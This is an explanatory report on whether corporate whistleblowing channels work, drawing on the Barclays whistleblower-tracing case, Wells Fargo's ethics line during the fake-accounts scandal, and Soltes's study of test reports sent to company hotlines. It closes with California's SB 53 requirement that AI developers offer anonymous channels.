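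The FCA expects the champion to be a non-executive director, a board member who does not help run the business. The champion does not have to handle individual cases but should have enough authority, information and independent legal advice to oversee the people who do. In principle, this gives a worried compliance officer someone to approach who does not work for the chief executive. But on July 5, 2016, Staley received the champion's monthly report, which listed the two letters as linked cases. The FCA's notice does not describe any steps the champion took to keep him away from the cases.

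SYSC 18 does not expressly forbid a firm to try to identify an anonymous reporter. A firm could argue that a failed search victimizes nobody, because nobody was harmed at work. That may be one reason the regulators relied on Staley's general duty of care. An explicit ban on such searches, with a narrow exception that only an independent person could approve, would be easier for a security officer to cite to a chief executive.

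### Which safeguards worked

The bank's procedures worked well for the first week. The letter reached the right team within hours, the team treated it as whistleblowing even though it seemed to come from outside, and senior colleagues told the chief executive to stop, which he did at first. Once the board learned of his second attempt, it investigated him and went to the regulators within months.

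The second attempt got past these safeguards because they relied on people to pass on the truth by word of mouth. Hamblin reports that the head of the whistleblowing team had told the security chief not to look for the author without express approval from compliance. Security apparently took Staley's word that he had that approval. A call to compliance would have ended the search before anyone contacted the postal inspector.

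Compliance knew that Staley had already tried once to identify the letter writer, but it kept giving him updates on an investigation in which he was a witness. The bank also exempted its most senior managers and directors from its yearly whistleblowing training, according to Hamblin, even though they had the most power to misuse the system.

In the end, luck or careful posting protected the writer. The security staff had the envelope and the time of purchase, and failed only because they could not get the video. Someone who reported through a web form on a company computer might have left a much clearer trail.

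### Three years of special reporting

The PRA's *Written Notice* (2018) to Barclays says that an investigation found that parts of the bank's whistleblowing controls needed strengthening. Barclays then agreed to requirements that the Bank of England called the first of their kind for a regulated firm. Its *Voluntary Application for Imposition of Requirements* covers 2018 to 2020. For each year, Barclays had to tell the regulators how many whistleblowing cases involved allegations against its directors or senior managers, and give details of each. It also had to report any case in which it had tried to identify an anonymous whistleblower. Its whistleblowers' champions had to attest personally each year that its systems and controls were sound.

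This is a useful form of verification because it covers exactly what went wrong. A general report on "whistleblowing culture" could easily have omitted an attempt to trace a letter. But the bank could report only what it knew. Compliance did not know about the second attempt in 2016, so if it had filed such a report that autumn, it might have left out the search in good faith. The personal attestation helps, because a champion who signs the statement has good reason to ask the security department what it has been doing.

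Unlike the nuclear regulator at Millstone, the regulators of Barclays did not require outsiders to interview staff, so a low number of cases against senior managers would have been hard to interpret.

New York's regulator went somewhat further. Under the settlement, it was to oversee the bank's whistleblowing functions, according to Bloomberg Law's *Barclays Fined by New York After CEO Tried to Find Whistleblower* (2018). It also gave all the firms it regulates a list of ten elements of a good whistleblowing program, including protecting anonymity, managing conflicts of interest and following up valid complaints. Mayer Brown's *Consumer Finance Monthly Breakfast Briefing* (2019) reproduces the list.

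### The FCA's 2018 review of other banks

The FCA also checked how other banks were applying the new rules. It sampled a range of retail banks and some wholesale ones, though its *Retail and Wholesale Banking* does not give the number. The reviewers looked at policies and procedures, the champion's role, the annual reports to boards, and training.

All the banks had appointed a suitably senior and independent champion, and most had produced the annual report. But many had not fully implemented the rules. Most needed to improve how they documented investigations, and most gave managers and investigators the same training as everyone else. Some annual reports lacked detail, especially at banks with few cases. Some banks had wrongly told employees to raise a concern internally before going to the FCA, which could have deterred frightened employees from reporting at all.

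A few banks had practices that others could copy. One monitored whistleblowers' employment records for 12 to 18 months after an investigation to see whether they had suffered for reporting, a kind of evidence that Boeing has not published. At another, the champion asked some whistleblowers directly whether they had. A third let people leave their contact details with an outside hotline company, which passed on the bank's questions without telling the bank who they were. Several banks had surveyed their staff, and some had asked whistleblowing charities to review their arrangements.

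The FCA concluded that the rules were helping banks handle cases fairly and protect whistleblowers. Its published method gives limited support for this, because it mentions no interviews with whistleblowers, no test reports and no tracing of real cases through the files. A reviewer using the same method at Barclays in June 2016 would have found a written policy, a specialist team and a ban on retaliation, and would probably have been satisfied.

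### The rules and the figures in 2025 and 2026

The FCA marked the review as historical in August 2025, but the main duties in SYSC 18 are still those of September 2016. The chapter's latest update, in January 2026, changed only a list of related legislation. The full chapter applies to insurers and to banks other than small deposit takers, and other firms may adopt it as good practice. A bank that settles a dispute with a worker must state in the agreement that the worker can still make a legally protected disclosure. It also may not ask them to sign a warranty that requires them to reveal that they have made one, which would be another way to identify an anonymous reporter.

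People can also report directly to the FCA. It received 333 reports containing 886 allegations between April and June 2026, according to the FCA's *Whistleblowing quarterly data 2026 Q2* (2026). Chmiel (2026), in *FCA Takes Significant Action in 56 Whistleblowing Cases, Up Sevenfold*, adds that 102 of the reports were anonymous and that 21 of the allegations were about firms' own whistleblowing arrangements. The FCA closed 395 cases in the same three months:

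| Outcome | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Significant action, such as enforcement or restrictions on a firm | 56 | 14% |
| Lesser action, such as a visit or a request for information | 114 | 29% |
| Informed the FCA's work, with no direct action | 193 | 49% |
| No indication of harm | 14 | 4% |
| Other | 18 | 5% |

Significant action had risen from 2.3% of closed cases a year earlier. But the share that led to any direct action was about the same, 43% compared with 44%, so the FCA seems to have acted more forcefully but no more often.

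These figures are weak evidence of whether any bank's channel works. The FCA does not name the firms, citing legal limits on disclosure, so outsiders cannot make the comparison Thompson proposed for nuclear plants, between complaints made to the regulator and those made internally. The FCA could make it, since it can ask banks for their internal numbers.

The FCA's own treatment of whistleblowers is also in dispute. In October 2026 a group of members of Parliament called for an independent investigation after the death of a whistleblower, Simon Andriesz, according to Slaughter and May's *Financial Regulation Weekly Bulletin* (2026). The group said an earlier FCA survey, which was sent to 68 of 1,041 whistleblowers and drew 21 replies, let the FCA "mark its own homework". The FCA responded that it had given feedback on all 1,252 reports it closed in the past year. It has asked Lea Paterson,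 a newly appointed independent member of its board, to review how it dealt with Andriesz, and expects to share any findings in early 2027. The government is consulting on broader protection for whistleblowers and new duties for employers, according to Akin's *UK Whistleblowing Update* (2026).

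## Wells Fargo's ethics line during the fake-accounts scandal

Wells Fargo, a large American bank, received thousands of reports about one kind of misconduct. It investigated them and got rid of about a thousand employees a year, but the misconduct continued. The fullest account is the bank's *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017), which the independent members of its board produced with a law firm. The firm conducted 100 interviews and searched more than 35 million documents.

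### Why employees opened the accounts

Wells Fargo's branches belonged to a division called the Community Bank, which Carrie Tolstedt led from 2007. Each year the division set sales targets, which managers passed down from the regions to the branches. A checking account, a savings account and a credit card each counted as a sale. People at the bank called the targets "50/50 plans" because the division's leaders expected only half the regions to meet them. A banker who fell short could miss a bonus, get a poor review or lose their job.

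Some bankers met their targets by opening accounts that customers had not asked for. The bank tracked how many new accounts received a deposit, so some bankers moved a customer's money into the new account to make it look as if the customer wanted it. A consultant later identified about 1.5 million deposit accounts that bankers may have opened without permission and funded in this way. In September 2016 the bank settled with two federal regulators and the Los Angeles city attorney for $185 million.

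### A report's path through the EthicsLine

Suppose that in 2012 a teller called the bank's EthicsLine, with or without giving a name, to say that a colleague was opening accounts without customers' consent. The report went to Corporate Security, whose Internal Investigations group looked into employee misconduct. The group recorded the allegation in a database as a "sales integrity violation", with a subtype such as "customer consent". If the investigator confirmed it, the group could recommend dismissing the colleague, though others made the final decision. The group also decided whether to file a suspicious activity report with the government, and the case then ended.

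The channel worked well in some ways. Wells Fargo's directors found that Internal Investigations worked independently of the branches and that its investigators did not seem to feel pressure to drop sales cases. In November 2015 a bank officer reported that 75% of these investigations were confirming fraud or a breach of policy, which would have impressed anyone judging the channel by its share of substantiated reports.

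The way the bank categorized cases made the problem look less serious than it was. Its "sales integrity" category included both bankers who swapped referral credits among themselves, which did not harm customers, and bankers who opened accounts in customers' names without their consent. "Customer consent" was the largest subtype, making up 39% of sales allegations from 2008 to early 2016. Several executives nevertheless thought of the whole category as "gaming", meaning employees cheating the bonus scheme at the bank's expense. The general counsel sat on two committees that received reports of high or rising numbers of sales cases in April 2012, October 2012 and February 2013. The next report, in August 2013, was the first of these to list the types of conduct involved.

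| Quarter | Sales-practice allegations | Resulting dismissals and resignations |
|---|---|---|
| April–June 2007 | 288 | 61 |
| October–December 2013 | 1,469 | 447 |
| January–March 2016 | 958 | 162 |

The allegations include referrals as well as calls to the EthicsLine. The workforce also grew, but allegations per employee still nearly tripled between 2007 and the peak. Publicity may have added to the peak, since the Los Angeles Times published its first articles on the misconduct that quarter.

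The later fall was probably real, at least in part. The share of new accounts in which customers deposited money dropped below 80% in 2012 but passed 95% by 2016. The bank began to ease its sales targets in 2013.

### Dismissing the banker and keeping the target

In 2004, a manager in the bank's Internal Investigations group identified the cause in a report on sales cases, which had risen from 63 in 2000 to a projected 680 that year. The manager concluded that employees felt they could not meet their sales goals without cheating and feared losing their jobs if they missed them. The report recommended that the bank consider reducing or dropping the goals. It went to the chief auditor, a senior employment lawyer and others, but when a task force wrote to Tolstedt four months later, it left out the manager's conclusion. The bank dropped the goals in October 2016.

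In the meantime, the bank treated each case as one person's dishonesty. An investigator established whether a banker had broken the rules. If so, the bank dismissed the banker and gave the replacement the same kind of sales target. The directors' lawyers later read 1,341 records of cases that had ended in dismissal or resignation. Most of the employees had admitted misconduct, and they frequently blamed pressure to sell. Although the lawyers did not choose the records at random, and people about to lose their jobs have reason to blame someone else, the same explanation appeared repeatedly in the bank's own files.

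The ethics line rarely led investigators to anyone senior. In nine of the records, employees accused district managers, one level above branch managers, of directing the misconduct. Between 2011 and 2015, only nine people ranked above branch manager left as a result of a sales investigation.

In 2011 Wells Fargo dismissed 13 bankers and tellers at one California branch. They wrote to the chief executive, John Stumpf, saying that managers had condoned their conduct and that the same thing was happening across the Community Bank. An internal project team then studied the problem and recommended in 2012 that the bank stop raising its sales goals. The bank lowered the goals slightly for 2013, but they were still too high to meet.

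By late 2013 Stumpf knew that about 1% of the division's staff were losing their jobs over sales violations each year. He took this as a sign that the other 99% were following the rules. But the 1% included only those the bank had caught, and it was a different 1% every year. About 5,300 people lost their jobs this way between January 2011 and March 2016.

The bank's auditors reasoned similarly. In December 2013 they rated the handling of sales allegations "Effective" because the bank was finding violations, investigating them and firing the people responsible. They had not reviewed individual allegations or interviewed bankers about the causes. A year earlier, they had approved the bonus plans based mainly on the plan documents.

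### What reached the board

Before 2014, the board's audit committee received figures on sales cases in most quarters. The figures were in a report of 50 to 150 pages that also covered embezzlement and expense fraud, and the summary at the front almost never included them. The directors concluded that before February 2014, nobody had told the board that sales practices were a noteworthy risk.

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, was less forgiving. Its *Lessons Learned Review of Supervision of Sales Practices at Wells Fargo* (2017) said that the board had received regular reports since 2005 showing that sales violations were the largest group of EthicsLine cases. This account and the directors' can both be true, but the directors were judging their own board.

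What happened in May 2015 is harder to put down to long reports. Los Angeles had just sued the bank, and the board's risk committee wanted a briefing. Stumpf told the people preparing it that the directors would want to know how many employees the bank had dismissed. A draft gave the figure of about 1% a year, but the drafters deleted it during a conference call. Nobody the lawyers interviewed could remember why. Emails suggest that the Community Bank's own risk officer, Claudia Russ Anderson, argued that the figure was unreliable, and that Tolstedt backed her. The head of Internal Investigations had defended the data, which showed 1,229 dismissals and resignations in 2013 and 1,293 in 2014. (Tolstedt declined an interview, so her side of the story is missing.)

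The committee was told that 230 people had lost their jobs after one investigation, and that the cause was deliberate misconduct by individuals. Directors were left thinking the problem was largely confined to Southern California. They were highly critical of the presentation, but did not get the correct totals until a report to the audit committee a year later. They learned of the 5,300 firings from the September 2016 settlement.

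### Employees who lost their jobs after reporting

The Labor Department's Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) investigates retaliation complaints under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. It found against Wells Fargo in at least three cases in which the employee had used the ethics line.

A Wells Fargo manager in the Los Angeles area reported two of his bankers for suspected fraud. The bank removed him from his post, gave him 90 days to find another within the company, and dismissed him when he couldn't. In April 2017 OSHA ordered the bank to reinstate him and pay about $5.4 million, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *OSHA orders Wells Fargo to reinstate whistleblower, fully restore lost earnings* (2017).

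The second, Claudia Ponce de Leon, managed a branch in Pomona, California. In 2011 she reported that bankers were opening accounts without customers' knowledge. The bank fired her three weeks after she called the ethics line, according to American Banker's *Wells Fargo fighting order to rehire whistleblower*, although OSHA dated the dismissal to September. In July 2017, the U.S. Department of Labor's *OSHA orders Wells Fargo to reinstate SoCal whistleblower* announced that the bank had been ordered to reinstate her and pay $577,500.

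The bank replied that it had fired Ponce de Leon because colleagues repeatedly complained about how she treated them, and that OSHA had not interviewed several witnesses who could confirm this. *Wells Fargo, Ending Its Appeal, Settles Whistleblower's $577K Retaliation Case* (Barber, 2018) quotes the bank's statement. The bank refused to take her back while it appealed, even though reinstatement orders take effect immediately. It settled with her in January 2018 on confidential terms. American Banker reported that, until that month, the bank had paid nothing to her or the Los Angeles manager.

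The U.S. Department of Labor's *US Department of Labor orders Wells Fargo to pay more than $22M* describes the third case, which came later and did not involve fake accounts. The bank dismissed a Chicago-area commercial banking manager in 2019, after the manager had repeatedly reported concerns to managers and the ethics line. The bank at first gave no reason, then said the dismissal was part of a restructuring. OSHA found in 2022 that the bank had not treated other managers in the restructuring the same way. All three orders were an investigating agency's findings, which the bank could contest before a judge.

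The directors' lawyers, by contrast, said in April 2017 that they had not identified a pattern of retaliation, but they were still investigating. They had read ten case files in their first round and approached 11 former employees, three of whom agreed to talk. They were also looking for "purposeful" retaliation, while OSHA needed to find only that an employee's report had contributed to the dismissal.

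The bank's employment lawyers tried a more promising method, looking for employees who had given their names to the EthicsLine and were disciplined within 12 months, and adding others who had alleged retaliation in the press. They identified 885 employees and had concerns about eight of the files. To interpret the number of named callers who were disciplined, a reviewer would also need to know how often similar employees who never called were disciplined. The method cannot cover anonymous callers whose managers guessed who they were.

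### Checks that would have found the pattern

A test report would probably not have revealed the problem at Wells Fargo, because the bank would have opened a case, investigated it and closed it. Staff surveys didn't reveal it either. Stumpf took comfort from their good results, and the directors later said the positive headline scores had contributed to the bank's failure to understand the problem. Between 30% and 41% of the division's staff left each year, so many of the unhappiest had presumably left before anyone could survey them.

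Tracing 50 closed cases would have been a better check. It would have shown that the correction in most confirmed cases was an employee's departure, and that usually nothing had changed for the next person in the job.

A reviewer could also have grouped the cases by the reasons employees gave. Sales pressure came up repeatedly, which pointed to targets that the whole division shared. Grouping the cases only by place would have misleadingly suggested a local problem, because California had 28% of all sales allegations. California also had a great many employees, and per employee it was still among the five worst states but no longer stood out.

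The quickest check would have been to compare the board's papers with the database. The May 2015 briefing gave the number as 230, while the database listed 2,522 dismissals and resignations for the same two years. Someone who did not work for Tolstedt would have had to make the comparison and report the result directly to the board.

Wells Fargo's new chief executive, Tim Sloan, accepted the directors' findings in a statement (Wells Fargo, 2017). By then the bank had combined its ethics office, Internal Investigations and the oversight of complaints into one office that reports to the full board at least twice a year. It had also started emailing customers shortly after anyone opened an account in their name. These emails can expose a fake account even if no employee dares to report it.

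### What the regulator did about 700 complaints

OCC examiners had an early chance to make these checks themselves. At a meeting on January 13, 2010, they asked Tolstedt about 700 whistleblower complaints of cheating on the incentive plans. She answered that the bank's culture encouraged valid complaints, and that the bank investigated and dealt with them. The examiners needed to read the files to find out whether this was true. The OCC reviewers found no evidence that the examiners had looked for the cause or required the bank to analyze the risks.

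Later examinations had the same weakness as the bank's own audits. A 2010 examination assessed how the bank handled whistleblower reports but did not raise concerns that sales cheating was the largest category of cases. In 2011, a planned 66-day review of staff pay shrank to a 20-day review of the auditors' work on pay. In 2013, examiners reviewed how the bank handled EthicsLine allegations without testing any of the allegations. They saw nothing in the bonus program that would encourage aggressive selling, and told the bank so in January 2014, after the Los Angeles Times articles appeared.

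The OCC also lost track of reports that came to it directly. Between March 2012 and September 2016, its supervisors of large banks received 14 whistleblower cases about sales practices at Wells Fargo, and eight had no documents on file. The Treasury Office of Inspector General's *Prior to 2015, OCC Missed Opportunities to Analyze and Address Inappropriate Sales* (2021) also criticizes the OCC.

The OCC had noticed that Wells Fargo managed complaints badly, and in March 2010 it told the bank to set up a company-wide complaint management system. The OCC delayed its follow-up, then closed the demand in October 2013 although the bank had not fully met it, and moved what remained into a broader demand with a deadline of January 2016. It then made complaint management part of its 2016 consent order, a formal enforcement action. When the OCC's reviewers finished their work in April 2017, the bank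 had still not fixed the problem.

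## Test reports sent to the hotlines of 250 companies

In the summer and fall of 2017, Eugene Soltes, a professor at Harvard Business School, sent invented questions about misconduct to the hotlines of large American companies to see whether anyone would answer. The reviewers of Boeing, Millstone and Wells Fargo read files or interviewed staff, but none describes sending a test report. Soltes's *Paper Versus Practice* (2020) reports that a fifth of the companies he tested had a fault in at least one reporting route and that about 10% did not respond in time. An earlier version, *The Difficulty of Being Good* (2018), gives more detail on the method and results.

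Auditors do not normally check whether the hotlines that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires actually work, and regulators historically had not checked either.

### How Soltes chose the companies

Soltes started with the companies in a standard database of US-listed stocks at the end of 2016. He removed real estate investment trusts, which his questions did not suit, and companies incorporated abroad, which left 3,643. He then kept only the 685 companies in two stock indexes of large and medium-sized firms, because staff at small companies might have found several odd questions in two months suspicious, and fewer small companies let people report in writing. He drew 250 of the 685 at random.

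The companies' average market value was about $32 billion, nearly five times the average for all companies in the database. Large companies are more likely to have a compliance department, so Soltes expected his sample to make hotlines look better than they generally are.

### Four invented questions

Each company was due to receive four questions, all written as if by an employee who wanted advice:

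- **Bribery.** A city council member wants to use the company's parking lot for an event at his child's school. The council makes zoning decisions that affect the company. Is it all right to say yes?
- **Financial manipulation.** A supervisor wants to delay paying some invoices to balance this quarter's budget. Should the employee go along with it?
- **Harassment.** A photo on Facebook shows a colleague at a white-supremacist rally, holding a sign with a swastika. Does that violate company policy?
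- **Discrimination.** An employee who does not drink for religious reasons is missing out on work with clients who like to drink. What should the employee do?

Soltes took ideas for the test reports from trade magazines and news stories, then showed drafts to experienced compliance officers who did not work for any company in the sample. They found the first drafts too precise and neatly written to pass for real reports, so he made them more casual.

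He named no one in the questions and added words like "suppose." Asking for advice had two advantages over making an accusation. It called for an answer he could see, whereas companies often do not tell a reporter what they did about a complaint. It also gave the company less reason to start an expensive investigation.

Some web forms required more information, so Soltes prepared standard answers, for example that the incident had happened once, at headquarters. If a form made him state his relationship to the company, he left it on "employee" but added that he did not want to give his position. He hoped this would avoid an outright lie, though he knew the company would probably take him for an employee.

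He had also planned to make some reports by phone. In a trial, however, the people who took his calls wrote down such different versions that companies would not have received the same question. One call cut off after 11 minutes, and his next attempt cut off at the same point in the conversation, after 13 minutes. So he used web forms, or email where a company had no form, and sent the questions in random order over two months.

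He checked for a response about two weeks after each question. He ignored automatic acknowledgments but counted a request for more information as a response. If a company closed the case without writing back, or wrote nothing within 14 days, he counted the question as closed without an answer. He never replied to the companies' questions.

### Broken links and disconnected lines

Soltes separately tested every phone and web hotline in the sample that he could reach. By phone, he asked whether he could make an anonymous report and, if so, said he would call back. On the web, he followed the link the company had published, usually in its code of conduct. He could not test 19 companies, some of which kept the contact details behind an employee login.

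Of the other 231 companies, 49 had at least one fault. There were 53 faults: 43 on the web, five in email and five on the telephone, even though more companies had a telephone line (214) than a web form (154). In 20 cases the link led only to a hotline vendor's general website, and an employee who called the vendor would have had to get the right address from the employer. In 13 cases the form required information such as a location but did not list the correct answer. Four email addresses bounced messages, and two telephone lines were disconnected.

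Two of the faults removed anonymity. One company's address for anonymous reports accepted email only from identifiable company accounts. At another, the woman who answered the telephone told Soltes he had the wrong number. She later used caller ID to call him back, said he had reached the right number, and offered to take an anonymous report.

The 20% figure overstates how many companies had no working channel. The faults that Soltes considered serious enough to block a report seem to account for only 16 of the 53. Only four companies had more than one fault, so an employee who reached a dead web page could often have phoned instead. Some companies may also have given staff a newer link internally. But a frightened employee who sees an error page may not try again, and one who avoids company computers may depend on the public link.

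Soltes suspects that many of these hotlines once worked but that nobody maintained them. Outside firms ran about 90% of the telephone lines, and two vendors, NAVEX and Convercent, hosted about 90% of the web forms. A company that relies on a vendor may not notice when its own page stops working.

Companies' own disclosures reveal few such problems. Audit Analytics' *Considering Internal Whistleblower Systems When Evaluating External Risk* reports that 244 companies had disclosed a missing or inadequate hotline or whistleblower policy as a "material weakness" since 2008. That count covers thousands of companies over about a decade, while Soltes found 49 faulty hotlines in a sample of 250. A bad link may not be serious enough to disclose, but it still hinders an employee who needs the hotline.

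### How many companies answered, and what they said

| Question | Number sent | Closed without an answer | Average days to respond | Average words in response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bribery | 152 | 15 (9.9%) | 5.1 | 116 |
| Financial manipulation | 161 | 12 (7.5%) | 4.1 | 175 |
| Harassment | 164 | 19 (11.6%) | 4.2 | 135 |
| Discrimination | 161 | 18 (11.2%) | 5.3 | 145 |
| All | 638 | 64 (10.0%) | 4.7 | 143 |

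Companies answered nine out of ten questions within two weeks. This is good evidence against a lawyer's view, quoted by Soltes, that many employers set up hotlines for legal cover and never follow up. The differences in reply rates between the four subjects were too small to rule out chance, but companies responded about a day faster to the invoice question than to those about bribery and discrimination. They responded to the rally question almost as quickly as to the invoice question, possibly because such rallies were in the news.

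The table covers only 638 questions, although four questions to each of 250 companies would have made 1,000. Most of the missing companies presumably had no web form or email address that Soltes could use. The 90% is therefore the reply rate for questions delivered in writing, and the rate for employees telephoning a random company might have been higher or lower.

Some prompt replies were poor. Most companies asked for more information about the parking lot, but 46 gave a definite answer without more information. Of these, 52% approved the request. (ProMarket, a University of Chicago blog, wrongly gives 52% as the share of all companies that received the question.) One company said that lending the lot would make it "a good steward to the community," while another said its anti-bribery and lobbying policies specifically prohibited doing so.

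Soltes found similar disagreement about the invoices. Some companies warned of possible financial fraud, while others saw ordinary cash management as long as the accounts showed the unpaid bills. The question was vague enough to support either reading. Companies were more likely to call the matter serious when a named person signed the reply (18%, compared with 4%). Two companies sent the employee to local human resources staff. The table counts both replies as successes, though those staff might not have been able to recognize an accounting problem.

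### Which companies did worse

Soltes compared the results with each company's size, age, growth, legal record and employee ratings, but these explained very little. For example, these factors and the type of question together accounted for about 3% of the variation in response times.

Surprisingly, he found that companies that a statistical model rated as more likely to have weak financial controls had fewer hotline faults and were less likely to leave the bribery and invoice questions unanswered. He also found weak evidence that companies with recent criminal violations had more faults, even though a conviction often leads to a review of the company's compliance program.

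However, companies with weaker predicted controls were more likely to discourage anonymity in their codes of conduct, as 33 of the 250 did. So were companies with a larger number of recent violations, with an estimated chance of 10% for a company with one violation and 17% for a company with three. Soltes thought that discouraging anonymity undermined the purpose of an anonymous hotline. But he counted statements that merely encouraged people to give their names, and the nuclear regulator, the NRC, also prefers names for practical reasons.

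Because these results follow no simple pattern, a regulator could not identify the broken hotlines from companies' finances or legal records, so someone has to test each one.

### Whether it was right to deceive the companies

Soltes's university decided that the study was not research on human subjects because he was writing to companies rather than people. That may be correct under the research rules, but people still read the questions and spent time answering them. They did not know they were part of a study and could not refuse.

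The university's lawyers were more worried, because a company that lost money by relying on a false statement from Soltes might sue him for fraudulent misrepresentation. Partly for this reason, he asked about things that might happen and did not answer requests for details. He also agreed not to name the companies, since a bad result could damage their reputations.

These precautions did not remove every risk. One company replied to the invoice question that it had hired an outside forensics expert. If it did so because of the question, the test cost it money. The rally question was riskier for employees because it described a man who worked for the company, and an investigator trying to identify him might have suspected a real employee. Staff may also have set aside a genuine complaint to deal with an invented one.

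Soltes does not mention telling the companies afterwards that the questions were invented or which of their links were broken. Telling them would have ended any needless investigation and helped them fix the links, but it might also have provoked the lawsuits the university feared.

The study's benefits still probably outweighed the harm. The law already required these companies to have a working channel, and they could have prepared for the test if Soltes had warned them. He sent each company at most four short messages, and the results could help many employees who need a hotline later.

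A test is easier to justify if the company's board has agreed to it and the staff who receive reports have not been told when it will happen. Unlike an outsider, the board can have someone stop the investigation before it reaches any employee and can make sure that real reports take priority.

### What the test could not show

Soltes could see whether a company replied, but not whether it would have investigated. He gives the example of the security company ADT. Its forensic audit manager wrote that the hotline had received more than 100 allegations of fraud a year, and that before 2014 nobody had adequately investigated those worth pursuing. In one case, ADT received more than seven calls over two years about what turned out to be a scheme to steal from it. ADT lost more than $100,000, and the manager thought that properly investigating the first call might have limited the loss to $7,000.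 The same hotline could have answered all four of Soltes's questions promptly.

An invented report can reveal that a hotline demands a company email address, but it can't show how a manager treats someone suspected of using the hotline, because the employee doesn't exist. Two real employees of the medical company MiMedx reported in 2016 that it was improperly inflating its revenue. According to Audit Analytics, MiMedx denied it and sued them, and they sued in turn, alleging retaliation. An internal investigation later confirmed misconduct.

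The test also left out employees who never report because they don't know about the hotline or don't trust it. And a reply may not satisfy the person who gets it. Soltes cites a figure from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, that 83% of the people who reported to its whistleblower program had first raised the matter internally. The figure doesn't show how often internal reporting fails, because people whose employers fixed the problem had less reason to go to the SEC.

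### Reports and lawsuits at more than 1,000 companies

Soltes could see only what a reporter sees, but Stubben and Welch, who linked heavier hotline use to fewer lawsuits, had the companies' internal records. NAVEX gave them data on nearly two million reports to more than 1,000 US public companies, which they analyzed in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020). The data showed what kind of problem each report concerned, whether the sender was anonymous, how often managers opened the report and what the outcome was. NAVEX withheld names and the text of the reports to protect the people involved.

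More than half the reports (54.9%) were about human resources matters such as harassment and discrimination. Another 15.7% were about business integrity, such as bribery or falsified records, and 8.1% were about workplace safety. Only 0.7% were about accounting, the subject for which the law requires a hotline.

The published study, which also covers government fines, links more reports to fewer fines and lawsuits and to lower payments, after allowing for other differences between the companies. In the earlier version, which the researchers summarized on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, the link was weaker over one year than over three. An increase of one standard deviation in hotline use was associated with 3.9% fewer pending lawsuits and 8.9% less in settlements the following year.

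The reports may have let managers fix problems before anyone sued. But the heavier users were older and more profitable. Among the larger companies, they also had stronger corporate governance, and companies whose accounts showed possible signs of manipulated earnings used their hotlines less. In Financial Advisor's *Whistleblowing can signal that your firm is doing something right*, Welch acknowledges that larger, more profitable firms can spend more on governance, including hotlines. Good managers could therefore produce both more reports and fewer lawsuits, even if the reports did not prevent any lawsuits. Statistical models can adjust for profits, but managers' honesty and willingness to listen to their staff are much harder to measure.

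Every company in the data had a NAVEX hotline, so the study can compare heavier with lighter use but can't show what would happen if a company without a hotline set one up. Fines and lawsuits are also incomplete measures of harm, because they leave out harm that regulators and victims never discover.

An experiment could separate these explanations by giving hotlines to some groups at random, and some laboratory work of this kind exists. *Internal whistleblowing systems without proper sanctions may backfire* (2023) tested such systems when punishment for misconduct was mild and hesitant, which its authors consider usual in practice. As the title indicates, a hotline may do harm under those conditions. People in a laboratory have far less at stake than employees, but the result is a reason not to assume that a hotline must help.

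### What the yearly benchmarks can tell a company

Companies can compare their own figures with yearly benchmarks from hotline vendors. NAVEX publishes what it calls the largest, based on 2.37 million reports that 4,052 organizations received in 2025. The median organization received 1.65 reports per 100 employees, a record, and substantiated 44% of them. It took 28 days to close a case, up from 21 the year before. Safecall (2026), another vendor, reports that 56% of cases were anonymous, close to the 58% that Soltes quotes from NAVEX's data for 2016.

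All these figures come from hotline vendors describing their own customers, who may take reporting more seriously than other employers do. Outsiders cannot check the underlying records, and the vendors have a commercial interest in presenting a rise in reports as good news.

The middle half of NAVEX's organizations received between 0.71 and 4.36 reports per 100 employees, so one company could receive six times as many as another without either being unusual. The rate depends a lot on what a company counts. The median was 1.06 for organizations that counted only reports to their web and telephone hotlines, and 2.36 for those that also counted concerns from emails and conversations with managers.

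NAVEX also leaves out any organization with fewer than ten reports in the year. A company with 300 employees is therefore included only if it received at least 3.3 reports per 100 employees. This probably helps explain why the median for organizations with fewer than 2,500 employees was 3.27, while the median for every larger size group was below 1.5. A small AI developer that compared itself with that 3.27 median could wrongly conclude that its staff were unusually silent.

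The share of reports substantiated is just as hard to interpret. Wells Fargo substantiated 75% of its sales cases in 2015, well above NAVEX's median, yet the misconduct continued. Organizations in the NAVEX data substantiated only 16% of retaliation complaints. Many of the others may have been mistaken, but retaliation is also hard to prove, and the employers were investigating themselves.

Mitratech's *2026 State of Ethics Hotlines Report* (2026), based on 49,189 reports, interprets such numbers more carefully than most marketing material does. It treats a low count as reassuring only if other evidence shows that staff know about the hotline, get quick answers and do not fear retaliation. Reports from technology and telecommunications companies fell 35.9% in 2025. Mitratech suggests that layoffs may have contributed, but warns that employees could also be keeping quiet. It advises companies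 to regularly simulate a sensitive report to see how managers and human resources staff would handle it.

### What prosecutors and ISO expect companies to check

American companies have a financial reason to test their hotlines. If a company is convicted of a crime, having an effective compliance program at the time can reduce its fine by as much as 95%, according to Soltes. Prosecutors can also consider the program when deciding whether to bring charges.

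In its guidance for prosecutors, *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs*, the Justice Department says they should ask whether employees know about the company's hotline and feel comfortable using it, whether the company analyzes reports for patterns, and whether it periodically tests the hotline, for example by tracking a report from start to finish. The department's *Corporate Enforcement* page, which includes a policy from March 2026, lists the September 2024 version of the guidance.

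Tracking a report this way can reveal things Soltes could not see, such as who investigated, whether that person was independent and whether anyone fixed the problem. But the guidance lists questions rather than fixed requirements, and prosecutors normally ask them only once a company is in trouble. A company that chooses which report to track can pick one it handled well. Soltes complained that prosecutors typically relied on evidence from the company itself, gathered after the misconduct came to light. He proposed that the FBI call the hotline before prosecutors decide on charges.

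ISO's whistleblowing guideline, ISO 37002, is meant for routine use by any organization. Its chapter on evaluation covers monitoring and measurement, internal audit, and management review. The guide *Does your whistleblowing programme actually work?*, by the vendor Speeki, lists the practical decisions involved, including what to measure, who will measure it, how and when.

ISO defines an audit as systematic and independent, but an organization may audit itself internally or hire someone to do it. ISO defines effectiveness as how far an organization carries out its planned activities and achieves its planned results. The guideline suggests ambitious results, including protection for whistleblowers and less wrongdoing, but each organization sets its own objectives. A company that planned only to acknowledge every report within a week could therefore meet the definition without fixing any problems.

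## California's requirement for anonymous channels at AI developers

Since January 1, 2026, California has required the largest AI developers to give some of their employees an anonymous way to report catastrophic risks and violations of the state's AI safety law, SB 53 (the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act). Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law in September 2025. Like the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, SB 53 requires a channel but does not require anyone to check that it works.

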